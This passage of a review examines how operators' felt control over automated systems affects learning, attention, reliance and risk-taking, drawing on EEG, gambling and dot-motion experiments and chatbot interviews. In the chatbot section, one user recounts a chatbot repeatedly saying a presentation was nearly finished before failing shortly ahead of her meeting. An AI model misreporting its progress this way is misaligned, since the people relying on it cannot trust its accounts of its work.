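Their review separates experiments that vary how much choice people have from those that vary how reliably a result follows an action. Operators can lose either kind of control. A pilot who follows the heading chosen by the autopilot has lost the choice, even if the aircraft responds perfectly to her input, while a pilot whose controls work intermittently can still choose a heading but can't rely on the result. Giersiepen's EEG studies address the loss of choice but not the loss of reliable results.

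### Learning from one's own choices and imposed ones

Even if people process the results of their own choices more strongly, they don't simply learn more from them. In four experiments published in 2020, Chambon and colleagues had participants learn which options were more likely to bring rewards. On some trials participants chose an option themselves, and on others they had to take the one the computer had selected.

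The researchers fitted a standard learning model to people's choices. Each option has an estimated value $V$, which changes after every result $r$:

$$V_{\text{new}} = V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

The difference $r - V$ is the prediction error, which is positive when the result is better than expected. The learning rate $\alpha$ determines how far the estimate moves. If $\alpha$ is 0, people ignore the result, and if it is 1, they judge the option by the latest result alone.

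People gave more weight to good surprises than to bad ones after free choices, but weighted both about equally after imposed choices. When they chose freely and also saw what the rejected option would have brought, they gave more weight to bad surprises about that option than to good ones. Chambon and colleagues call this a choice-confirmation bias because people learn most from results that suggest they chose well.

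An example with illustrative numbers shows the effect. Suppose two pilots begin with a value of 0.5 for a particular route. It goes well the first time (a result of 1) and badly the second time (a result of 0). One pilot chose the route herself and has learning rates of 0.4 for good surprises and 0.2 for bad ones. The other followed the system's choice and has a rate of 0.3 for both:

| | At the start | After the good result | After the bad result |
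|---|---|---|---|
| Own choice | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Imposed choice | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

After the same two flights, the first pilot thinks better of the route than she did at the start, and the second thinks worse of it. In this respect, having less choice makes learning less biased without weakening it. The bias may still be useful, since in simulations by Chambon and colleagues it led to the best performance both when rewards were rare and when they were common.

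The bias was just as strong whether people chose by pressing a key or by not pressing one, so it seems to depend on making the decision rather than on moving. Supervisors often decide by letting the system continue. A supervisor who thinks of this as her own choice may be slow to learn from its bad results.

An operator who only follows the system's choices also can't explore the alternatives, however much control she feels she has. *Controllability boosts neural and cognitive signatures of changes-of-mind in uncertain environments* points out that people can deliberately seek information about an alternative only if they control which options they sample. A pilot who always takes the suggested route learns how that route turns out but can't compare it with the one she would have flown.

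### When feedback can't be trusted

*Sense of Agency as a Gate for Cognitive Control*, a conference poster by Grote, Schneider and colleagues (2026), reports an experiment on feedback that varied in reliability. Thirty-five people judged colours in a task adjusted to their ability. The feedback was accurate in one condition and included errors in the other two. These errors seemed to come either from the participants themselves or from the system. The researchers recorded EEG and occasionally interrupted participants to ask about their thoughts.

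Compared with accurate feedback, apparent system errors made people slower and less accurate. To find out why, Grote and colleagues used a diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, one for each answer. The drift rate $v$ is the quality of the evidence, and the boundary separation $a$ is how much of it the person requires. With the noise fixed at 1 and no initial preference for either answer, the simplest version gives

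$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-va}}, \qquad \text{mean decision time} = \frac{a}{2v}\cdot\frac{1-e^{-va}}{1+e^{-va}}$$

The model distinguishes people who have become more cautious from people who are processing the colours less well. With illustrative values:

| | $v$ | $a$ | Correct | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.0 | 2.0 | 88% | 0.76 s |
| Poorer evidence | 0.8 | 2.0 | 83% | 0.83 s |
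| More caution | 1.0 | 2.4 | 92% | 1.00 s |

Caution makes people slower but more accurate, whereas poorer evidence makes them slower and less accurate. Grote and colleagues found poorer evidence (a lower drift rate) but no change in caution (boundary separation). People also took longer over the parts of a response outside the decision, such as seeing the colour and pressing the key.

The EEG suggests that people had disengaged before the colour appeared. Alpha and beta brain rhythms normally weaken when a person prepares to attend and respond, but they weakened less when agency was compromised. Midfrontal theta increased after people's own errors when the feedback was accurate, and after conflicts between their actions and the feedback when the feedback was corrupted. Participants seem to have switched from checking their own performance to checking the feedback.

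Grote and colleagues conclude that people use their sense of agency to judge how reliable feedback is, and invest effort accordingly. But unreliable feedback is also less useful, so a person who feels fully in control of her key presses still has little reason to prepare carefully if the system may mark a correct answer as wrong. To isolate the effect of agency, an experiment would have to change felt control while keeping the feedback equally informative.

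### Weaker responses but clearer perception

These results suggest that people process signals more strongly when they have more control. But research on sensory attenuation has often found that the brain responds less to a tone that a person triggers than to the same tone from an outside source. According to the comparator model, this happens because the forward model predicts the tone and the brain reduces its response to what it has predicted.

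The French project BLADE, which the aerospace laboratory ONERA began in 2019, seems to contradict this. According to *Decoding and monitoring operators' cognitive states*, the project summary published by the French research funding agency ANR, people felt more control over events they could predict and perceived them more clearly than unpredicted ones. Machine-learning algorithms could also identify the predicted events better from brain signals.

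Both findings can be true because they concern different comparisons. Attenuation experiments usually compare a tone the person triggers with one triggered by something else, while the BLADE summary compares events people could predict with events they couldn't. Causing an event is separate from predicting it, since a passenger can see a turn coming and a driver can cause a skid unexpectedly.

The measures differ as well. Attenuation experiments often measure the size of a brain response, while an algorithm needs responses that differ consistently from one event to another. A common measure of how well two signals can be told apart is the difference between their averages, divided by the random variation around them:

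$$d' = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sigma}$$

Suppose two unpredicted tones evoke average responses of 10 and 8, with a standard deviation of 4, so $d' = 0.5$. If prediction reduces the averages to 7 and 5.5 and the standard deviation to 2, $d'$ rises to 0.75. Both responses are weaker, but the tones are easier to tell apart. The BLADE summary lists the N1, P2 and P3 as signatures of prediction but doesn't state whether they were larger or smaller, so its results don't rule out this pattern.

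Caspar and colleagues may have found no attenuation because, as they note, their tones came later than the short period after an action in which attenuation occurs. Attention can also counteract attenuation. Someone who knows when a signal will come can attend to it then, which may strengthen a response that prediction alone would weaken. Kaiser and colleagues warn that both attention and predictable timing can change attenuation without any change in agency.

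It is also doubtful whether attenuation measures the sense of agency. When researchers compared key presses and tones with identical timing, the N1 was smaller if people judged that they had caused the tone, but Hughes and Gooding (2025) found no such link in *ERP correlates of agency processing in joint action*. In their study, a participant and a researcher together moved a Ouija-style board containing a computer mouse. The pointer's position after seven seconds determined whether a tone sounded, and a shrinking ring made the timing equally predictable in every condition.

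The 46 people in the EEG analysis felt most responsible when they moved the board alone and least when they only held it while the researcher moved it. The peak of the N1 wave did not differ between these conditions, although its early part differed between shared and solo movement. The P2, a slightly later wave, differed between the researcher's control and the other conditions. Hughes and Gooding also describe experiments in which people could trigger a sound by doing nothing. Controlling whether the sound played did not reduce the N1 in those experiments, which suggests that N1 attenuation depends more on predictions about movement than on agency.

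The content of the signal also matters. Attenuation experiments mostly use tones that carry no information about performance, whereas the feedback-related negativity and midfrontal theta are responses to feedback about success or failure. A pilot's brain might respond less to the click of a switch she has just pressed and more to a message that her turn avoided the other aircraft. A small N1 after the click would then not be evidence that she had stopped monitoring the flight. Most operators' displays are also visual, and the evidence for attenuation of visual effects is sparse and ambiguous.

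### From laboratory tasks to automated systems

The EEG part of Houdoyer's thesis, *Aligning Minds and Machines*, is the most direct attempt to study these processes with an automated system. Three experiments examined the brain activity behind the effects of automation and explanations on agency. Another part studied continuous interaction between people and AI. A driver sees overlapping events, so researchers can't easily isolate the response to any one of them. Houdoyer therefore trained EEGNet, a neural network designed for EEG, to distinguish levels of automation and of explanation directly from the continuous recording.

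The thesis abstract describes the resulting patterns as associated with agency but gives no accuracy figures. Even high accuracy would not show that the network had detected the sense of agency. People move their hands less when a car steers itself and read more when it gives explanations, so the network could use traces of movement or reading to tell the conditions apart. A stricter test would be whether the network can predict how much control people report when the level of automation and the explanation stay the same.

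BLADE similarly aimed to detect when operators lose engagement so that the automation can adjust. EEG could predict where people were directing their attention, and the speed at which their pupils widened helped to show whether they were attending to one place or several. The experiments tested volunteers in a laboratory, although the summary extends the results on prediction to operators of opaque systems.

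In the other studies, people acted alone, with another person, or with a partner they believed was a person. Giersiepen's imposed choices and the computer's selections in the experiments by Chambon and colleagues resemble a system that makes a decision and leaves the operator to carry it out, so those results should apply to automation better than the rest. The balloon task is a less certain guide. Beyer and colleagues attribute the drop in agency partly to people thinking about what the other player might do, and operators may not think about an autopilot this way, or may do so only when it behaves unpredictably.

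None of these experiments tested whether a weaker response to results makes supervisors miss a real failure. The search tasks also lasted seconds, while a supervisor may watch for hours. But if people do attend more to what they control, designers should be careful about which part of a task they leave to the operator. A driver who controls the speed while the automation steers might keep her sense of agency, but she could also pay more attention to the speedometer and less to the steering, where the automation's failures would appear.

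## How felt control changes reliance, effort and risk-taking

After noticing a system's message, an operator must decide whether to follow it, how carefully to check it and how much risk to accept. Her sense of agency might influence each decision. For example, a pilot who feels that the autopilot's turns are partly her own may be more willing to leave it on, or may wait longer before stepping in.

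Pagliari and colleagues propose that explaining a system's decisions strengthens the operator's sense of agency, which in turn makes the system more acceptable to her. The experiments behind this idea mostly varied what people saw or how much the system did, and then measured agency, so they are better evidence about the causes of felt control than about its effects.

### From explanation to acceptance

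The proposal is a causal chain:

$$\text{explanation} \rightarrow \text{sense of agency} \rightarrow \text{acceptability}$$

Pagliari and colleagues observe that people may reject a reliable, efficient and useful system because they also want to feel in charge of it. An operator who does not accept a system may never delegate anything to it, or may switch it off. If felt control makes operators more likely to accept a system, and acceptance makes them more likely to use it, designers could choose explanations by how much they raise felt control.

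Acceptability is a judgement of the whole system, which is different from accepting a particular recommendation. A pilot may find an autopilot useful and satisfying but still reject a heading it proposes. Pagliari and colleagues don't want explanations that merely persuade operators to agree, and they warn that there can be little difference between explanation and manipulation.

An explanation could also make a system more acceptable without affecting agency, for example by improving the operator's results or making the system look competent. The most direct test of the chain would change felt control separately from the information. The flash in Nakashima and Kumada's braking experiments might do this, since it raised ratings of control without changing when people pressed the key or where the circle stopped. An experimenter could randomly choose half of the operators to receive an explanation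 and, independently, half to see the flash. If the flash also made the system more acceptable, that would support the link from felt control to acceptance. No experiment described here has tried this.

The usual alternative is a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Let $X$ be 1 if a person sees the explanation and 0 if not, $M$ her agency rating and $Y$ her acceptability rating:

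$$M = i_1 + aX + e_1, \qquad Y = i_2 + c'X + bM + e_2$$

Here $i_1$ and $i_2$ are constants, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are error terms. The coefficient $a$ is the effect of the explanation on agency. The coefficient $b$ is the difference in acceptability between people who saw the same thing but differ by one point in agency. The total effect is the sum of the indirect effect, $ab$, and the direct effect, $c'$.

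If researchers assign explanations at random, $a$ and the total effect are causal, but $b$ is not necessarily causal because the researchers did not assign people's level of agency. To interpret $ab$ as an effect that passes through agency, they have to assume that agency came before acceptability and that nothing else influenced both.

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that an explanation only improves performance, by one point on average. Performance also varies between people, with a variance of 1. Each point of performance adds one point to the agency rating and ten to acceptability, and the agency ratings contain random noise that also has a variance of 1. Agency has no effect on acceptability at all. The analysis would still give

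$$a = 1, \qquad b = \frac{10 \times 1}{1 + 1} = 5, \qquad ab = 5$$

The total effect is 10, so the analysis would wrongly attribute half of it to agency. Collecting more data would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

### How the chain fits the published results

The experiments by Le Goff and colleagues are the main earlier evidence that messages from a system raise felt control, which in turn raises acceptability. Their display showed the word "AVOID" with an arrow, and a mark on a circle showed the direction the system had selected. According to Pagliari and colleagues, one of whom also worked on those experiments, the messages raised both felt control and acceptability. These results fit that explanation, but they would also occur if the messages had raised each separately.

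The same is true of *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions*. People who could see the system's confidence felt more agency and liked the system more, but they also performed better, which could explain both results, as in the example above. The driving experiment by Le Bars and colleagues concerns only the first link.

In the follow-up by Vantrepotte and colleagues, more reliable systems were more acceptable but produced weaker binding. If binding measures the sense of agency, this contradicts the second link in the chain. Vantrepotte and colleagues reply that the two measures "do not index the same thing". That would remove the contradiction, but the experiment then couldn't support the chain either, because binding would reflect effort and there would be no separate measure of felt control.

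The follow-up's display results fit the chain better. Showing the system's confidence strengthened binding and significantly improved satisfaction only with the least reliable system. Binding and satisfaction therefore rose together when the display changed, but not when reliability changed. An effect of agency on acceptability can explain both patterns only if reliability also makes a system more acceptable in some other way, which is plausible, since people like systems that are usually right.

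Variables other than felt control can act as mediators just as well. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested whether explanations written by a language model helped people with charts that show how an AI reaches its decisions. The explanations raised trust by 0.255 points, of which 0.239 (about 94%) was statistically mediated by how well people felt they understood the AI (95% confidence interval 0.115 to 0.380). The remaining direct effect was 0.016 (p = 0.708). The researchers measured perceived understanding but did not vary it, so this analysis relies on the same assumptions.

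Explanations may also make a system more acceptable to operators without changing their decisions. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations drew participants' gaze, and several participants said the explanations made them more willing to follow the AI. But the explanations did not significantly change how often participants accepted its recommendations or how confident they were in their decisions. The paper compares this with earlier work on "placebic" explanations, which raise trust regardless of their content.

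### Automation in a gambling task

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, used mediation analysis to study what people do rather than how much they like a system. Participants did a standard gambling task in which they inflated a balloon on a screen. Each pump earns a little money, and people can stop at any time and keep what they have earned. If the balloon bursts, which happens at an unpredictable size, they lose the money for that balloon. The main measure of risk-taking is the average number of pumps on balloons that did not burst.

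In the first experiment, 55 students either pumped by hand or started inflating the balloon and let the computer continue at about the same speed. They stopped after an average of 17.0 pumps by hand and 14.8 when the computer pumped (d = 0.55). This experiment did not measure agency.

The second experiment had 43 students and varied only how a balloon started. After that, the computer added ten pumps a second until the participant pressed the space bar, so people had the same control over the risk in every condition. After each balloon, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they had felt in control of the inflation:

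| Level of automation | What the system decided about the start | Felt control | Average pumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 5.12 | Not significantly different from low automation |
| Low | Which key to press | 4.58 | 21.7 |
| Medium | Which key to press and when | 4.10 | 21.2 |
| High | Everything | 3.77 | 20.5 |

Felt control fell with each increase in automation (F(3,126) = 26.8, partial η² = 0.39). Risk-taking changed less (F(3,126) = 6.4, partial η² = 0.13). The difference between low and high automation was 1.2 pumps, or about an eighth of a second at this speed. That is short enough for physical differences to matter, such as whether a participant's hand had to come back from another key. Felt control was higher with no automation than with low automation, but participants did not pump significantly more.

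The third experiment, with 51 students, added a warning that flashed for a tenth of a second when the balloon had reached between 45% and 55% of its bursting size. A more reliable system gave this warning more often, and participants read the system's reliability before each balloon:

| Chance of a warning | Felt control | Average pumps |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.46 | 32.5 |
| 50% | 3.72 | 34.6 |
| 80% | 3.91 | 37.4 |

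Chen and Zhang conclude that reliable automation makes people feel more in control and take more risks. But people can also use the warning to estimate how large the balloon can safely get. If it appears at pump 30, the bursting point must lie between 30/0.55 and 30/0.45, or roughly between pumps 55 and 67, so a participant can continue to pump 50 without risk. Without the warning, participants know only that the balloon will burst somewhere between pumps 20 and 80. The number of burst balloons did not differ significantly with reliability, as one would expect if people were using the information well and not gambling more.

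The result for reliability is also the opposite of the binding result in the dot-cloud task. Chen and Zhang suggest that missed warnings affect agency differently from false ones. A simpler explanation may be that the studies used different measures. Chen and Zhang asked people how much control they felt, whereas Vantrepotte and colleagues relied on time estimates. If binding reflects effort, a poor system could well increase binding and lower ratings of control.

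### What the mediation models can show

Chen and Zhang then tested whether felt control carried the effects of automation on risk-taking. The coefficients are in pumps per step of automation or reliability:

| Experiment | Through felt control | Direct effect | Chen and Zhang's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of automation | −0.44 (95% CI −0.52 to −0.36) | Not significant (95% CI −0.10 to 0.34) | Complete mediation |
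| Reliability | 0.55 (95% CI 0.42 to 0.70) | 2.14 (95% CI 1.73 to 2.56) | Partial mediation |

The mediation is called "complete" only because the direct effect was not significant. Its confidence interval extends to 0.34, so a direct effect in the opposite direction could be nearly as large as the indirect one. The paper gives the estimate as −0.001, but the middle of the interval is 0.12, so one of these figures is probably a misprint. In the reliability experiment, felt control accounts for 0.55 of a total of 2.69 pumps, or about a fifth. The rest is the direct effect, which may just be people using the warnings.

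A more serious problem is that participants rated their control after each balloon, when they already knew how it had turned out. Someone who lets a balloon grow large and stops it just in time has good reason to report a lot of control. Risk-taking could therefore have raised the ratings, which would produce the same coefficients.

The analysis also pooled the unburst balloons of all participants as if each came from a different person. If people who generally give high ratings also tend to stop late, $b$ will be positive even if nobody becomes bolder when they feel more in control. A paired comparison in the second experiment suggests that this is not the whole explanation, since people averaged 22.5 pumps on balloons with high ratings and 19.8 on those with low ratings. But it does not show whether the stronger feeling of control came before or after the extra pumps.

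Chen and Zhang's mediation model could have produced evidence against their explanation if felt control had not changed with automation, or had been unrelated to the number of pumps. They found both relationships, but this does not show that raising an operator's felt control would make her take more risks.

Chen and Zhang cite two experiments that come closer to changing the sense of agency itself, by showing the result of each pump either immediately or after a delay. In 2019 Damen found that people took more risks when results were immediate, and argued that feeling in control makes a risk seem smaller. In 2021 Karsh and colleagues found the same effect, although participants did not notice the delay or consciously change their strategy. Immediate results may reward the key press directly, so even this manipulation might change behaviour without changing how much control people feel.

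### Caution or disengagement

Pagliari and colleagues expect a weaker sense of agency to harm operators. They argue that people who feel less agency are less motivated and less willing to make an effort, and so less involved in the task. They also cite evidence that people remember things better when they feel agency over them, which could matter to a pilot who has to recall what the aircraft did a few minutes ago. But if a weaker sense of agency makes people more careful, some loss of felt control might help operators.

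In one driving study, people took much longer to brake in an emergency when they were using cruise control than when they controlled the speed themselves. In another, a car's reminders kept drivers' hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, but they still failed to stop it from hitting an object. But these studies compared amounts of automation. A driver on cruise control may brake late because her foot is further from the pedal, regardless of how much control she feels.

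The two views lead to different predictions for the balloon task. Once the computer is pumping, doing nothing is the risky option, so a disengaged participant should stop the balloon later. With high automation, people stopped it slightly earlier. This is weak evidence against disengagement, because each balloon lasted a few seconds and money was at stake throughout, which gave participants much more reason to stay alert than an operator who has watched an uneventful flight for three hours.

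### Doubt and a partner's answer

Operators also rely on a system when they doubt themselves. In *What the eyes, confidence, and partner's identity can tell about change of mind* (2024), Sanchez, Tomei and colleagues asked 14 people which of two clouds of dots was moving closer to the vertical. Participants answered and indicated whether they were sure, then saw a partner's answer and could keep their own or change it.

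In some blocks they believed that the partner was another person, and in others a machine-learning program. Both were fictitious and equally accurate, with correct answers on 80% of hard trials, 90% of intermediate ones and 100% of easy ones. When the partner disagreed, participants switched to its answer this often:

| | Participant's first answer was right | Participant's first answer was wrong |
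|---|---|---|
| Participant was sure | 15% | 23% |
| Participant was not sure | 61% | 65% |

There were only two possible answers, so a partner who disagreed with a correct participant was wrong. In those cases, unsure participants gave up their correct answer 61% of the time on average, though this varied widely between people (SD = 31 percentage points). At the same level of confidence, whether participants were right changed how often they gave up their answer by only 4 to 8 percentage points.

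Switching nevertheless raised participants' accuracy from 76% to 84%. The partner was right on 90% of trials, so always copying it would have raised accuracy further. Participants therefore relied on the partner too little on average but too much when it was wrong, because their doubt was a poor guide to whether it was right.

They also switched answers more often for the machine (54%) than for the supposed human (35%), although the two performed identically. They were slightly less sure of their first answers in the machine blocks, but in a mediation analysis this lower confidence explained little of the difference in switching. Sanchez and colleagues think people probably expected a machine to be better at this task.

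In the nurse-scheduling study, people also accepted more of the AI's recommendations when they were less confident in their own decisions, whether or not they came with explanations. Andrea Desantis, who coordinated the BLADE project and co-wrote the paper on the dot experiment, concludes in the project summary published by ANR that badly calibrated confidence can make people rely on a machine too much or reject good decisions without reason.

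### Confidence in a decision is not agency

None of this shows that people who feel less agency follow machines more, because the dot experiment measured confidence rather than agency, and a person can have either without the other. For example, a driver in fog may feel entirely in control of the car but have little idea whether she took the right exit.

The same difficulty can push felt control and confidence in opposite directions. Sanchez, Davranche and colleagues (2025), in *Action Planning Modulates Perceptual Confidence Through Action Monitoring Processes*, found that people were more confident when they had prepared a spatially mismatched action than a matching one, whether or not their answer was correct. They explain that people monitor a conflicting action more closely and may take that extra attention as a reason to feel sure. In the experiments with hidden arrows, by contrast,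 a mismatch between the arrow and the required key usually lowered felt control. The tasks differ, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

Acting can also make confidence more accurate. According to the BLADE summary, people distinguish their good decisions from their bad ones more easily when active than when passive. If that applies to supervisors, someone who only watches might be worse at judging when to doubt herself, and therefore when to follow the system. A designer could then improve reliance by giving her more to do, even if her feeling of control had no effect of its own.

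### Chatbot users who feel more capable

In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) used interviews to explore whether a feeling of agency keeps people using a system for months, which laboratory tasks can't show. Between April and July 2025 they studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore, most of them daily users of AI chatbots. Participants recorded short videos about their use and then gave interviews of about two hours in their homes or offices. Twelve gave a further interview.

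People most often reported that using AI had made them more able to shape their lives. They mentioned getting tasks done, thinking clearly, handling emotions and dealing with other people, and less often dealing with institutions. Beacock and colleagues argue that these perceived gains outweighed errors when people decided whether to keep using AI. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors, and it failed ten hours before the meeting, after repeated messages that it was nearly finished. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot, which she credited with helping her escape a religious cult.

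Beacock and colleagues define agency much more broadly than researchers who study key presses and tones do. They mean an overall sense of being capable, which they say can't be reduced to the feeling of controlling actions and their consequences. For example, a person could feel that a chatbot has transformed her career without feeling that she controls what it writes.

The study reports no effect size, and Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that these interviews cannot establish causes with certainty. The title's claim that perceived gains shape use is therefore an interpretation of how participants explained themselves. The claim is also limited because the study recruited daily users. This excluded anyone who had given up on chatbots after a serious error, so the sample was bound to contain people who had put up with errors. One participant used AI often without reporting any gain in agency,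 so such gains are not necessary for frequent use.

Some interview participants described a risk that the experiments can't show. They felt more capable now but feared that they were losing skills. One data analyst said he had stopped himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum because he thought he was becoming less intelligent. If he was right, his ability was declining while he felt more capable, and that feeling would encourage the chatbot use that caused the decline.

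### A possible loop

Operators receive one message after another, so these effects could feed back on each other. For a pilot supervising an autopilot, the loop would look like this:

1. A message changes how much control she feels.
2. Her felt control changes how much attention and effort she gives to the flight.
3. Her attention and effort change whether she checks, follows or overlooks the next message.
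4. What happens then, and how well she foresaw it, changes her felt control again.

A small loss of felt control could grow. A pilot who feels less in control may watch the autopilot less closely, so its next turn surprises her and she feels even less in control. The loss could also correct itself, if feeling less in control makes her try harder to understand what the autopilot is doing.

A simple model shows why the difference matters. Let $A_t$ be how far her felt control is from its usual level at message $t$. Suppose that a change in the automation shifts it by $d$ at every message, and that a fraction $g$ of the previous deviation carries over:

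$$A_{t+1} = d + gA_t, \qquad A_\infty = \frac{d}{1-g} \quad \text{for } |g|<1$$

If $d$ is −1 point and nothing carries over, she ends up one point lower. If $g$ is 0.5, she ends up two points lower, and if $g$ is −0.5, she ends up two-thirds of a point lower. These values are illustrative, and nobody has estimated $g$ for real operators.

Researchers have tested parts of the loop together, but in each case something is missing:

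| Study | What the researchers varied | What they measured together | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Leveraging human agency* | Visible confidence, free or forced choice | Agency, control used, performance, acceptability | Agency varied separately |
| Vantrepotte and colleagues | Visible confidence, reliability | Binding, performance, agreement, acceptability | Ratings of control, a measure of effort |
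| Chen and Zhang | Level of automation, reliability of warnings | Ratings of control, risk-taking | Attention, effort, ratings made before the outcome |
| Sanchez and colleagues | Identity of the partner | Confidence, changes of mind | Agency |

*Leveraging human agency* covers the most steps, and its results complicate the second. The display raised felt control but lowered the control people reported using, whereas Pagliari and colleagues expect a stronger sense of agency to make people more willing to exert effort. The display may have spared people unnecessary effort, which is good as long as the system is right.

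None of these experiments tracked any participant through the whole loop. Several also mixed their conditions from trial to trial so that the effects of one trial on the next would average out. This is good practice for measuring the effect of a single message, but it removes the carry-over that would show whether a loop exists.
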